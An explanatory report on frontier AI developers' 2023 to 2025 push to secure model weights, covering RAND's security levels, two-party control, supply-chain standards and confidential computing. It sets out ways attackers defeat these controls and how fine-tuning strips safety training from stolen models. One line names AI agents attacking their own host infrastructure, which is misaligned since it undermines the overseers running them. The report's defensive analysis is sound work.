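# How frontier AI developers campaigned for lab security, 2023 to 2025

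## Why stolen model weights matter, and how security is graded

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model. From 2023 the companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, began to argue in public that these files need protection from theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so most prominently, in congressional testimony, technical posts, safety policies and submissions to the White House. They promised security measures of their own and asked the government for help. Outsiders have since disputed how far the companies kept their promises and what they stood to gain by making them.

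### What a thief gets

A model's weights are numbers that are close to random before training. Training runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the output improves. The security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav explained in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that the result is a list of numbers, often billions or even trillions of them. For a leading model, the list takes up a terabyte or more, which still fits on a portable drive.

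Developers spend most of their money producing the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) whose vocabulary the later debate adopted, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts connect, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output.

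The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Some safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers that filter requests and answers and flag suspicious accounts. They don't protect a copy of the model running elsewhere. Other safeguards, such as refusing to help build a weapon, are trained into the weights, and a little more training can remove them. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing, according to the research summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues did so with a closed model, through its developer's customisation service, so keeping weights secret is not complete protection. But a developer can monitor that service and close it, and has no such control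 over a stolen file. Researchers have since tried to make models resist this kind of retraining, with limited success, and attackers can still disable the safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A theft may also pass unnoticed, because the original file stays where it was. Once copies spread, nobody can recall them.

The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do and on what people can already download. In late 2023 William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, since open models were catching up quickly. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued at the time that there was limited evidence of extra danger from open models. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, agreed that the open models of the day were not his main concern. He and RAND's researchers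 worried about later, stronger ones. The gap between closed and open models has since narrowed, to less than a year according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By that estimate, a thief would gain a lead of some months, which is probably worth a great deal to a rival state but less to an ordinary criminal.

### Why the file is hard to lock away

Developers cannot yet protect model weights the way a bank can protect a master encryption key. The bank can keep the key inside a sealed device that never releases it, because the key is tiny and the device can do all the work that needs it. A model answers each user by running the request through its weights, so the developer must load them onto many machines that take requests from the internet. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, describes how developers serve users from rented chips in shared data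 centres across several regions, with the weight file staying the same through millions of requests.

The developer's own staff also need the weights, to test the model and build new versions from it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed over how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested letting people use the weights through narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult, since most work does not require reading the whole file.

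The size of model weights gives them a security advantage over an AI company's other secrets. Terabytes take time to move, which gives a monitoring system a chance to catch the transfer, while an engineer can carry a training technique out of the building in their head. In RAND's follow-up report on such know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) therefore judged it far harder to contain than weights.

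### Who might steal weights

Criminals range from lone hobbyists to syndicates with years of experience and their own infrastructure. Competitors want the model without paying to train it, and they can get part of what they want without stealing the weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, so securing the weights does little to prevent it. US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

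An insider threat is the risk that an employee or contractor steals or leaks assets, willingly or under pressure. Insiders start with access that outsiders must gain, and an outsider who takes over an employee's account looks much like an insider. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

States have more money and patience than any other attacker, and some powers that criminals lack, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. They are also the attackers specialists now worry about most. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks the field's needs, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance. A newer potential attacker also emerged from the same exercise,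 the AI agent that attacks the infrastructure it runs on.

Most ways to steal model weights are ordinary espionage. An attacker can exploit faulty software, steal a password, find a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine, tamper with a supplier's product, walk into a building, or bribe someone who has access. Each can succeed on its own, so spending heavily to prevent one does not make up for neglecting another.

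The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited evidence that none occurred, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

Before 2024, AI companies had no agreed meaning for "secure" when they described their models. RAND built a scale, mainly from interviews, so that companies and governments could discuss security in the same terms. The team interviewed 32 experts according to its description of the method, or 31 according to its conclusion. Of the 32, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had experience at such organisations. The rest came from government, the security industry and insider-threat research.

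The team drew on the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods of getting at the weights, in nine categories. (An interim version in 2023 had about 40.) It included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each of five classes of attacker. Some debated the scores in workshops, and RAND took a rough average. It generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker could use the method that the measure blocks.

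| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Upper size of the attack, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access |
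| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 is mostly good ordinary practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 a company must also guard against its own staff, by reducing the number who can reach the weights and requiring a second person's approval for sensitive access (two-party control). SL4 adds confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory during processing) and requires that security at critical points not rely on software alone. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence,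 SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

The scale rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on the upper levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND is also more cautious about the top level. It says a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

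Some of the people who developed the scale also had a stake in it. According to the disclosure in the paper by Gekker and colleagues, Lahav, one of RAND's co-authors, co-founded Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which sells security testing to frontier developers. Employees of those developers made up nearly half of the people interviewed. The levels may still be sound, but a company that cites them is citing a standard that people in its own industry helped define.

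RAND judged that the top level, defending an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, was "currently not feasible". The missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from national security agencies, and RAND doubted that the work would happen without outside prompting. It also named eight urgent steps, including gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and setting up insider threat programmes. RAND thought most of these steps were feasible within about a year, and found that frontier developers had not yet fully carried them out.

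A year later, in 2025, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it at SL5, the top level. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of around 40 people that aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The task force now has more than 50 members, including decision-makers at AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

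### Where things stood in early 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, who had to apply for access. Within weeks a member of the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended sharing models with researchers. It also appeared to be asking websites to remove copies for copyright infringement.

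Press accounts described no break-in, and the debate that followed had little to do with security. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that commentators were citing the leak in arguments over open and closed research. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already kept their newest weights private, ostensibly to control misuse by the public, but had said little publicly about who might steal the files or how they would prevent it. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and also promised to protect its unreleased weights.

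By the end of the year, Clinton had told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", the weights of Claude.

### Main public statements, 2023 to 2025

- June 2023: Google publishes its Secure AI Framework, a set of security principles for AI systems.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, one of them to protect unreleased weights.
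- July 2023: Anthropic publishes *Frontier Model Security*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testifies to a US Senate subcommittee.
- September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security standards to what its models can do.
- October 2023: OpenAI states that it is investing in safeguards for unreleased weights, as VentureBeat reported.
- October 2023: A US executive order calls for developers of powerful models to report how they protect the weights.
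- December 2023: OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: OpenAI proposes six security measures for advanced AI infrastructure.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, with graded protection for weights.
- June 2024: OpenAI appoints Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board.
- February and April 2025: Google DeepMind and then OpenAI revise their frameworks.
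- March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the White House their proposals for a national AI plan.
- May 2025: Anthropic applies its ASL-3 Security Standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

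## Anthropic's case for security beyond commercial practice

On 25 July 2023, four days after seven AI companies made their commitments at the White House, Anthropic published a short post on its website about security at such companies. *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that future AI models could upend the economic and security affairs of whole nations, so developers had to protect their models and research to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". That afternoon Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and asked for security rules in stronger terms than the post had used.

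### Why ordinary security would not be enough

A company normally sets its security budget based on what a breach would cost it. Anthropic's argument implies that a frontier developer should consider more than its own losses, because much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on other people. The company did not describe that damage in the post, but Amodei described it to the Senate.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that is not in textbooks or search results. Models in 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from past progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models without proper safeguards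 would fill in all of them.

Anthropic had already added some safeguards. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which the company published the next day, describes changes in training that made harmful answers rarer and filters that made it harder to collect a whole chain of expert answers. But Amodei warned that bad actors could get round a careful developer by building their own model, adapting a powerful open one, or stealing one from the developer's servers. Training and filtering achieve little against an attacker who can take the model file and remove the safeguards.

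Outsiders had to take the biological findings largely on trust, because Anthropic published only a coarse summary and kept the details for private briefings. Less than two years later, the company judged the risk close enough to put stronger protections around a new model, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That decision fits the forecast, but it also relied on Anthropic's own judgement.

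Amodei also gave the senators a strategic reason for security. His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, which he traced from the machines that make chips to the finished models on the servers of companies like his own. He described those models as vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft, a term that links hacking to trade. A country that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival gains less if the rival can copy the models trained on those chips. Amodei added that a secure supply chain would let the United States impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead.

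The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Amodei returned to the point under questioning. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China, Amodei said he did not know much about that and raised the opposite worry, that American products would end up in the wrong places. He cited that day's post and said a company might spend millions of dollars on a model, and someday billions, only for a state, a criminal or a rogue organisation to steal it.

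The two statements of 25 July differ on whether security should be compulsory. Anthropic wrote in the post that many measures could begin as voluntary, and that in time "it may be appropriate" for governments to require them through purchasing rules or regulation. Amodei told the Senate that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards". He proposed no voluntary stage and did not say who would write the standards or check compliance. The statements are compatible if Anthropic wanted voluntary measures first and a law later, but a legislator who read only one of them could have misjudged how soon the company wanted that law.

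### How two-party control works

Anthropic's main recommendation was two-party control, the rule that nobody accesses a sensitive system alone. Anthropic compared it to a vault that opens only for two people with two keys, and said that manufacturing, food, medicine and finance already use some form of second review. It wanted developers to apply the rule to every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.

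For an engineer who has to repair a machine that runs the model, the rule works like this:

1. The engineer starts with no access. Their account cannot open the machine, however senior they are.
2. They request access and give a business reason, such as the number of the fault report.
3. A colleague reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. The system opens the machine to the engineer for a limited time, say two hours, and then shuts them out again.
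5. A log records who asked, who approved and what the engineer did.

Anthropic described the first four steps but did not mention a log. A security team needs a log to notice an unusual pattern of requests, or to find out afterwards who gave a thief access.

In two-party control, removing standing access matters as much as requiring a second person. With standing access, an engineer who once needed the weights may be able to reach them for years, and an attacker who steals that engineer's password can use it at any time. Under two-party control, the password alone is not enough to reach the weights.

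To illustrate how much the second person adds, suppose that each account with access has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, a made-up figure, independently of the others. Without two-party control, an attacker needs one account. If n accounts have access, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With two-party control, the attacker needs two accounts, one to make a request and one to approve it, and the chance that at least two are compromised is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

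| Accounts with access | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that at least two fall |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

With 200 accounts, the two-person rule helps, but the attacker still has a better than even chance. With 20, it cuts the risk by a factor of about eleven. Requiring a second person therefore doesn't replace the need to reduce the number of people with access, which some of RAND's experts wanted to bring down to the low tens. A company that cannot make such a cut can still restrict who approves requests. If 200 accounts can only make requests and five others can only approve them, the attacker needs one account from each group, and the chance drops to about 4%. The drawback is that five people must handle everyone's requests, including overnight during an outage.

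The real odds could be better or worse than the table suggests. An attacker has to control both accounts at the same time, so a company that detects break-ins quickly has better odds. But account compromises are rarely independent. One convincing fake login page can fool a dozen people in a morning, and a flaw in the login system can expose everyone.

Some attacks defeat the rule. Two employees who agree to steal the weights can approve each other's requests, and a foreign intelligence service that can bribe or threaten one person may manage two. A tired colleague may approve any request. If each false request had a one in ten chance of approval, an attacker who made seven would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one approved, unless the refusals raised an alarm. An attacker who controls the approval software can grant access to anyone. Even after a careful approval,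 an engineer with two hours of access to a machine can spend them copying the weights, unless another control prevents it. An AI company's rule also does not bind the staff of the cloud provider whose machines hold the weights.

Anthropic did not discuss these limits, though it did write that two-party control depends on many other good practices to work. It also argued that two-party control was practical, because major technology companies already used it against the most advanced attackers and even young labs without large budgets could adopt it.

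That answers the objection that the rule is too hard, but it is in tension with the claim that AI needs security far beyond commercial norms. If big technology companies already use two-party control, it is the best of commercial practice rather than beyond it. On the scale RAND later published, it belongs to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but the thieves Amodei named to the Senate included states. Anthropic accepted that it would have to go further as models grew more capable, but did not specify how. Converge Digest reported that by mid-2026 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's first security chief, was arguing that frontier developers need confidential computing to protect their weights across many data centres. That would guard against the cloud provider's staff, whom two-party control at the developer does not cover.

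### Two software standards and a chain of custody

The post's other technical recommendation was about how developers build software. A model depends on training code, the programs that serve users, and many third-party components. An attacker who slips a flaw into any of these may reach the weights without stealing anyone's password, or may alter the model itself.

Anthropic named two standards as the best available. One is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists practices for organisations that write software: preparing their staff and tools, protecting their code from tampering, looking for flaws before release, and fixing those found later.

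Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is narrower, covering the path from source code to finished program. It requires the producer to keep a record of what went into the program and which system built it. At the higher levels, the build system must sign the record and make it hard to forge.

Anthropic considered producing and deploying a model "almost identical" to doing the same with software, so it expected the standards to apply to models with little change. Used together, they would give every deployed model a chain of custody, a term that courts use for the record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. For a model, the record could list the training code and data, the system that ran the training, and a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. Before a server loads the weights file, it computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the recorded one. If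 someone has swapped the file or changed a single number in it, the two fingerprints will not match. Anthropic emphasised the benefit of provenance, meaning that others can use the record to trace a deployed model back to the company that developed it.

These measures protect mainly against sabotage. A stolen copy has the same fingerprint as the original, and the thief has no reason to check it. If the copy surfaced unchanged, the fingerprint would show where it came from, but a little further training changes the fingerprint. The standards make theft harder only indirectly, by reducing the flaws and poisoned components a thief could exploit.

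The comparison with software also has a weakness. Someone who doubts the record of an ordinary program can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the results. Hardly anyone can repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, and a repeat would probably not produce exactly the same model. Because the record is hard to reconstruct later, a developer has to keep it honestly from the start. Anthropic did see a need for some adaptation, and encouraged NIST to extend the SSDF to model development, calling the result a secure model development framework.

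### Government contracts and critical infrastructure

Anthropic looked to the government's purchasing power to get other companies to adopt these measures. Its precedent was a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, EO 14028, which directed the White House budget office to set guidelines for federal purchases. Anthropic said, without giving figures, that the software industry then invested heavily in meeting the SSDF to keep its federal contracts.

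Anthropic proposed that governments make two-party control and secure model development a condition for AI companies and cloud providers that want government contracts. Including cloud providers would extend some of the benefit to AI developers that sell nothing to any government, because many frontier developers train and run their models on machines rented from US cloud companies. Anthropic expected an effect "similar to broad market regulation", and sooner than regulation could arrive. Anthropic was itself a cloud customer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Amodei told Hawley that Google's investment in Anthropic had come with a commitment to spend on the cloud.

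Such a rule would not apply to a developer that owns its data centres and doesn't want government business. Cloud providers can secure their own staff and machines, but they don't normally decide which of a customer's employees may open the customer's files. Two-party control would therefore apply to an AI company's engineers only if the company itself sold to the government, or if its cloud provider required it by contract.

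Anthropic also wanted governments to treat advanced AI labs much like critical infrastructure, sectors such as banking whose failure would harm the whole country. The US government could, for example, make frontier AI a special part of the existing information technology sector. Anthropic's goal was for labs and government agencies to share information. A lab that detected a new kind of intrusion could warn its competitors, and agencies could pass on what they knew about foreign hackers, which companies can seldom find out for themselves.

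The company described no duties that might come with the status, such as reporting breaches to the government. On a forum that reposted Anthropic's text, one reader welcomed it but regretted the "paucity of details" on this cooperation. The comments there also list measures that Anthropic had not mentioned, including background checks on key staff, break-in tests by outsiders, and a policy for disclosing breaches.

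### What Anthropic had done by then

In July 2023 Anthropic had not finished implementing its own recommendations. It wrote in the post that it was "in the process of implementing" them, and Amodei told the Senate that the company was "moving to implement" them. Neither statement gave a date or listed the systems already protected. Anthropic launched Claude 2 that month and served customers with it while the measures were still incomplete.

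Anthropic's security programme was still new. Clinton had joined only in April, as the company's first chief information security officer, after more than a decade at Google, according to Databricks' speaker profile, *Jason Clinton*. A former employee who left in 2022 said in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), that the team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen by February 2024 and was due to double soon. Clinton told VentureBeat in late 2023 that protecting the weights took more of Anthropic's security resources than anything else. These accounts are evidence of effort, but they do not establish which controls were running.

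In *Security controls including securing model weights*, a later answer to the UK government, Anthropic called itself a "consistent advocate" for stronger security at frontier labs. It referred readers to its July 2023 post for details of its own practices, but that post described controls that were unfinished at the time.

### Later statements on espionage

In March 2025 Amodei spoke about theft again, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was summarising the proposals Anthropic had just sent the White House, one of which concerned industrial espionage, and he pointed to China's reputation for large-scale spying on companies. This time he described the theft of training methods rather than weights, and spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying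 to steal them and thought they "may be succeeding". He asked the government for more help defending companies like his.

Amodei mentioned no particular theft, so his remark is better evidence of his concerns than of actual thefts. Anthropic's 2023 recommendations also did not fully address this worry. Two-party control can limit who opens a folder of code, but a researcher with a good reason to read a few lines can remember them.

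Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said much less about theft when he appeared before a House committee on competition with China that June. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, called AI a proliferation problem as much as a contest between great powers. He asked mainly for stronger export controls on chips, more government testing of models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. He also recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights" in one sentence of an addendum. Such restrictions would bar companies from sending their weights to certain buyers abroad, but would not prevent theft.

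An export restriction could also affect companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*. He did want mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models.

The transcript of the June hearing, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains only brief remarks by Clark on securing AI companies themselves. He told one member that the country would want to develop its most powerful systems "under the full U.S. security umbrella", and told another that a federal framework for AI could include ways to harden the safety and security of AI companies. He did not explain what either would involve, though Anthropic had published its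 own list of measures two years earlier. Representative Hinson asked about the biggest threats from espionage and leaks of models, but she asked another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who talked about Chinese access to chips through cloud services and about open models.

That December, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, again put chips first. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. He also accused Chinese labs of using distillation to extract trade secrets from American companies and make up for their shortage of computing power. That shortage also gives a rival a reason to steal weights, because running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. Tighter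 chip controls therefore make protecting the weights more important.

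## OpenAI's case for new hardware and data-centre protections

Anthropic's 2023 proposals mostly concerned how an AI company's staff and suppliers should work. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, posted on the company's website on 3 May 2024, lists six security measures for the chips, networks and buildings that AI runs on. OpenAI wrote that putting them in place at the scale of advanced AI would take research and investment, so the post is closer to a research agenda than to a set of rules a company could adopt immediately.

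### Why OpenAI wanted more than existing controls

OpenAI argued that model weights are hard to protect because nearly all their value comes from using them online. Attackers can therefore target both the machines that serve users and those that researchers work on. A machine also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and anyone who takes over the machine while they are decrypted can copy them.

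Cryptocurrency owners can keep their keys offline in a "cold wallet", but an AI developer that kept its model weights offline could not serve its models to customers.

This shows that some copies must be online, but not how many, or how many people need access to them. RAND recommended reducing both numbers, and OpenAI discussed neither in the post. OpenAI conceded that conventional controls, such as monitoring networks and restricting access, can provide a strong defence, and it proposed the six measures as additions to them.

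OpenAI also didn't say what a thief might do with a stolen model. Amodei had told the Senate about biological weapons. OpenAI instead described AI as the most sought-after technology of the time, and weights as files that embody the algorithms, data and computing used to produce them. By that description, a theft would mainly harm the developer, or perhaps its country.

### How a chip can keep weights from its operator

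OpenAI gave the most detail on its first measure, trusted computing for AI accelerators. Accelerators are the specialised chips that run large models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). By trusted computing, OpenAI meant confidential computing, the protection that RAND's scale adds at SL4.

Companies have long encrypted files on disk and data crossing a network. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt then sits in memory in readable form. The model's weights are also readable in memory at that point. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, but these are still far too slow for a large model. The practical alternative is to decrypt the data in a sealed-off part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which even the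 machine's operating system cannot read.

OpenAI hoped that this ability would let anyone check that a GPU was genuine and unaltered. Weights could also stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU, so a thief who broke into the storage system would find only encrypted files. And a developer could encrypt weights for a particular GPU or group of GPUs, so that no other chip could decrypt them.

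That last property restricts only the encrypted file, and the chips can still run any unencrypted model. A thief who obtains one unencrypted copy of the weights can use it on ordinary hardware.

OpenAI did not explain how the parts would work together. Anthropic did so a year later, in a paper with the security-testing company Pattern Labs. The design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) works roughly as follows:

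1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with a cloud provider. The key that opens the file stays on a separate key server.
2. The provider's machine starts an enclave containing a program that loads and runs models. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of this program and of the software beneath it.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the fingerprints into a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation.
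4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved. If they differ, it withholds the key.
5. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The operator's equipment carries the message but cannot open it, because only the enclave holds the private key.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights, and the model is ready to run.

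An operator who recorded a valid report and sent it again later from a different machine would gain nothing, because the key server would encrypt its reply for the original enclave, whose private key the operator does not have.

Where the weights are decrypted depends on the hardware. In the cleaner design, the machine's main processor (CPU) passes them along still encrypted and only the GPU can decrypt them, much as OpenAI hoped. According to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by the Stanford group Hazy Research, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The group built a private chat system on it, in which a program on the CPU handled the unencrypted weights before the GPU did. The CPU therefore needed an enclave too, and a flaw in either chip could expose the weights.

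### One request on a hostile operator's machine

Suppose a doctor sends a question about a patient to a model in a data centre whose operator wants to steal both the question and the weights. The doctor's software requests and checks the enclave's attestation report, then encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. The operator's network and programs pass the message to the enclave but handle only encrypted data. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the question and runs the model. The operator controls the operating system, which on a normal machine can read any program's memory, but here the hardware blocks it from reading the enclave's. The enclave encrypts the answer before sending it back to the doctor over the operator's network.

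Many services may use a simpler arrangement, in which the operator's software decrypts the question before passing it to the enclave. The operator can then read everything the doctor asks, but still cannot read the weights. A service can therefore protect its model well but its users badly, or the reverse.

The operator has other options. The outcomes below follow from the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and from NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, in which the chipmaker lists what its technology does and does not protect against.

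| What the operator tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copying the weights file from disk | The operator gets an encrypted file, and can keep it in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption later |
| Reading memory or attaching debugging tools | The hardware blocks the attempt |
| Starting an altered program that copies out the weights | The fingerprint no longer matches, and the key server withholds the key |
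| Starting an old, approved program with a known flaw | The program gets the key unless the developer has withdrawn approval, and the operator can exploit the flaw |
| Changing the rules on the key server | The operator can get the key if the key server is under the operator's control |
| Attacking the chip physically, or inferring secrets from side effects such as timing | The attack may succeed |
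| Switching the machine off | The service stops, but the weights stay secret |

Attestation can show that a program is the approved one, but not that it is harmless. If someone slips a malicious line into the code before the developer approves it, the enclave will run that line with the weights in memory. A malformed request might also exploit an accidental bug and make the program leak what it holds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat the computers used to build the enclave program as a prime target. They recommend that each party be able to inspect the source code, build the program independently and compare the results. The loading program is small enough to make this practical.

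Staff with legitimate access are harder to guard against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps both its encrypted weights and its key server in an Amazon cloud account. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login can find the weights and their key, then edit one policy to get permission to use the key. A dishonest administrator could do the same without hacking anything. Confidential computing thus concentrates the risk in the few people who approve programs and set the key server's rules, so two-party control is still worth having for them.

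If the developer moves the key server to its own premises, the cloud provider is no longer involved, but the developer must then build a secure server and connect it over an outside network. A third option is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but that it is difficult with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage for a key.

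These protections cover a finished model answering requests. Researchers training the next version usually work with readable weights, and an unencrypted backup on an office server would let someone steal the weights despite the protections.

### How far the technology had come by 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in its leading proposal, confidential computing for GPUs. It wrote that early versions were "just hitting the market" and that both hardware and software needed work before the technology could run many large models at the required speed. It added that researchers had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in the older CPU versions, so nobody could expect the GPU versions to be flawless, and that success was "far from given".

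A year later the technology was usable but unproven at the largest scale. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design guide with a catalogue of risks, but did not announce that Claude ran this way. They treated the GPU as a single device and left out the security of the connections between GPUs. That is a large omission for a frontier developer, because its biggest models are spread over many linked GPUs that constantly pass pieces of the computation to one another.

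RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, also call for enclaves that are protected against physical attack. NVIDIA says its confidential computing does not stop such attacks, so a developer aiming for SL4 would need better hardware or, failing that, guards and locked cages.

By 2026 companies were selling the technology. In September the Canadian developer Cohere offered an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that runs models for business customers. Kerner reported that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider could see customers' data, and that Cohere planned to publish its serving software so outsiders could check this. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes enclaves on the CPU and GPU, with Intel checking the attestation reports. Cohere was selling privacy, but the same hardware can also hide a model's weights.

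The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released the same month, is meant to protect the weights directly. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, designed it for developers that must hand a model to a customer or a foreign cloud. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later. OPAQUE reported running the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up attestation evidence, and its 91 tests skip GPU verification entirely. Pogorelec also notes that a key server cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a signing key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware, and researchers have documented physical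 attacks on such chips.

NVIDIA has published a design for a similar purpose, in which a developer keeps exclusive control of its weights while the model runs on a customer's premises. Business demand probably funds this technology more than fear of theft does. That helps developers who want protection from spies, but if confidential computing leads them to install models in hundreds of customers' buildings, more people will have a chance to attack the hardware.

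The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. The same protections would then cover users' questions and the model weights, which the essay describes as an important step towards SL5.

### Networks, buildings and audits

OpenAI's second measure is network isolation. Security specialists often recommend an air gap, meaning that a sensitive machine has no connection to outside networks. OpenAI called the term underspecified, because someone has to manage every machine, which requires some form of access. It preferred to let the most sensitive work run without internet access, on networks designed to leave as few ways in and out as possible. Such isolation suits a training run but not a public chat service, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not fit every use.

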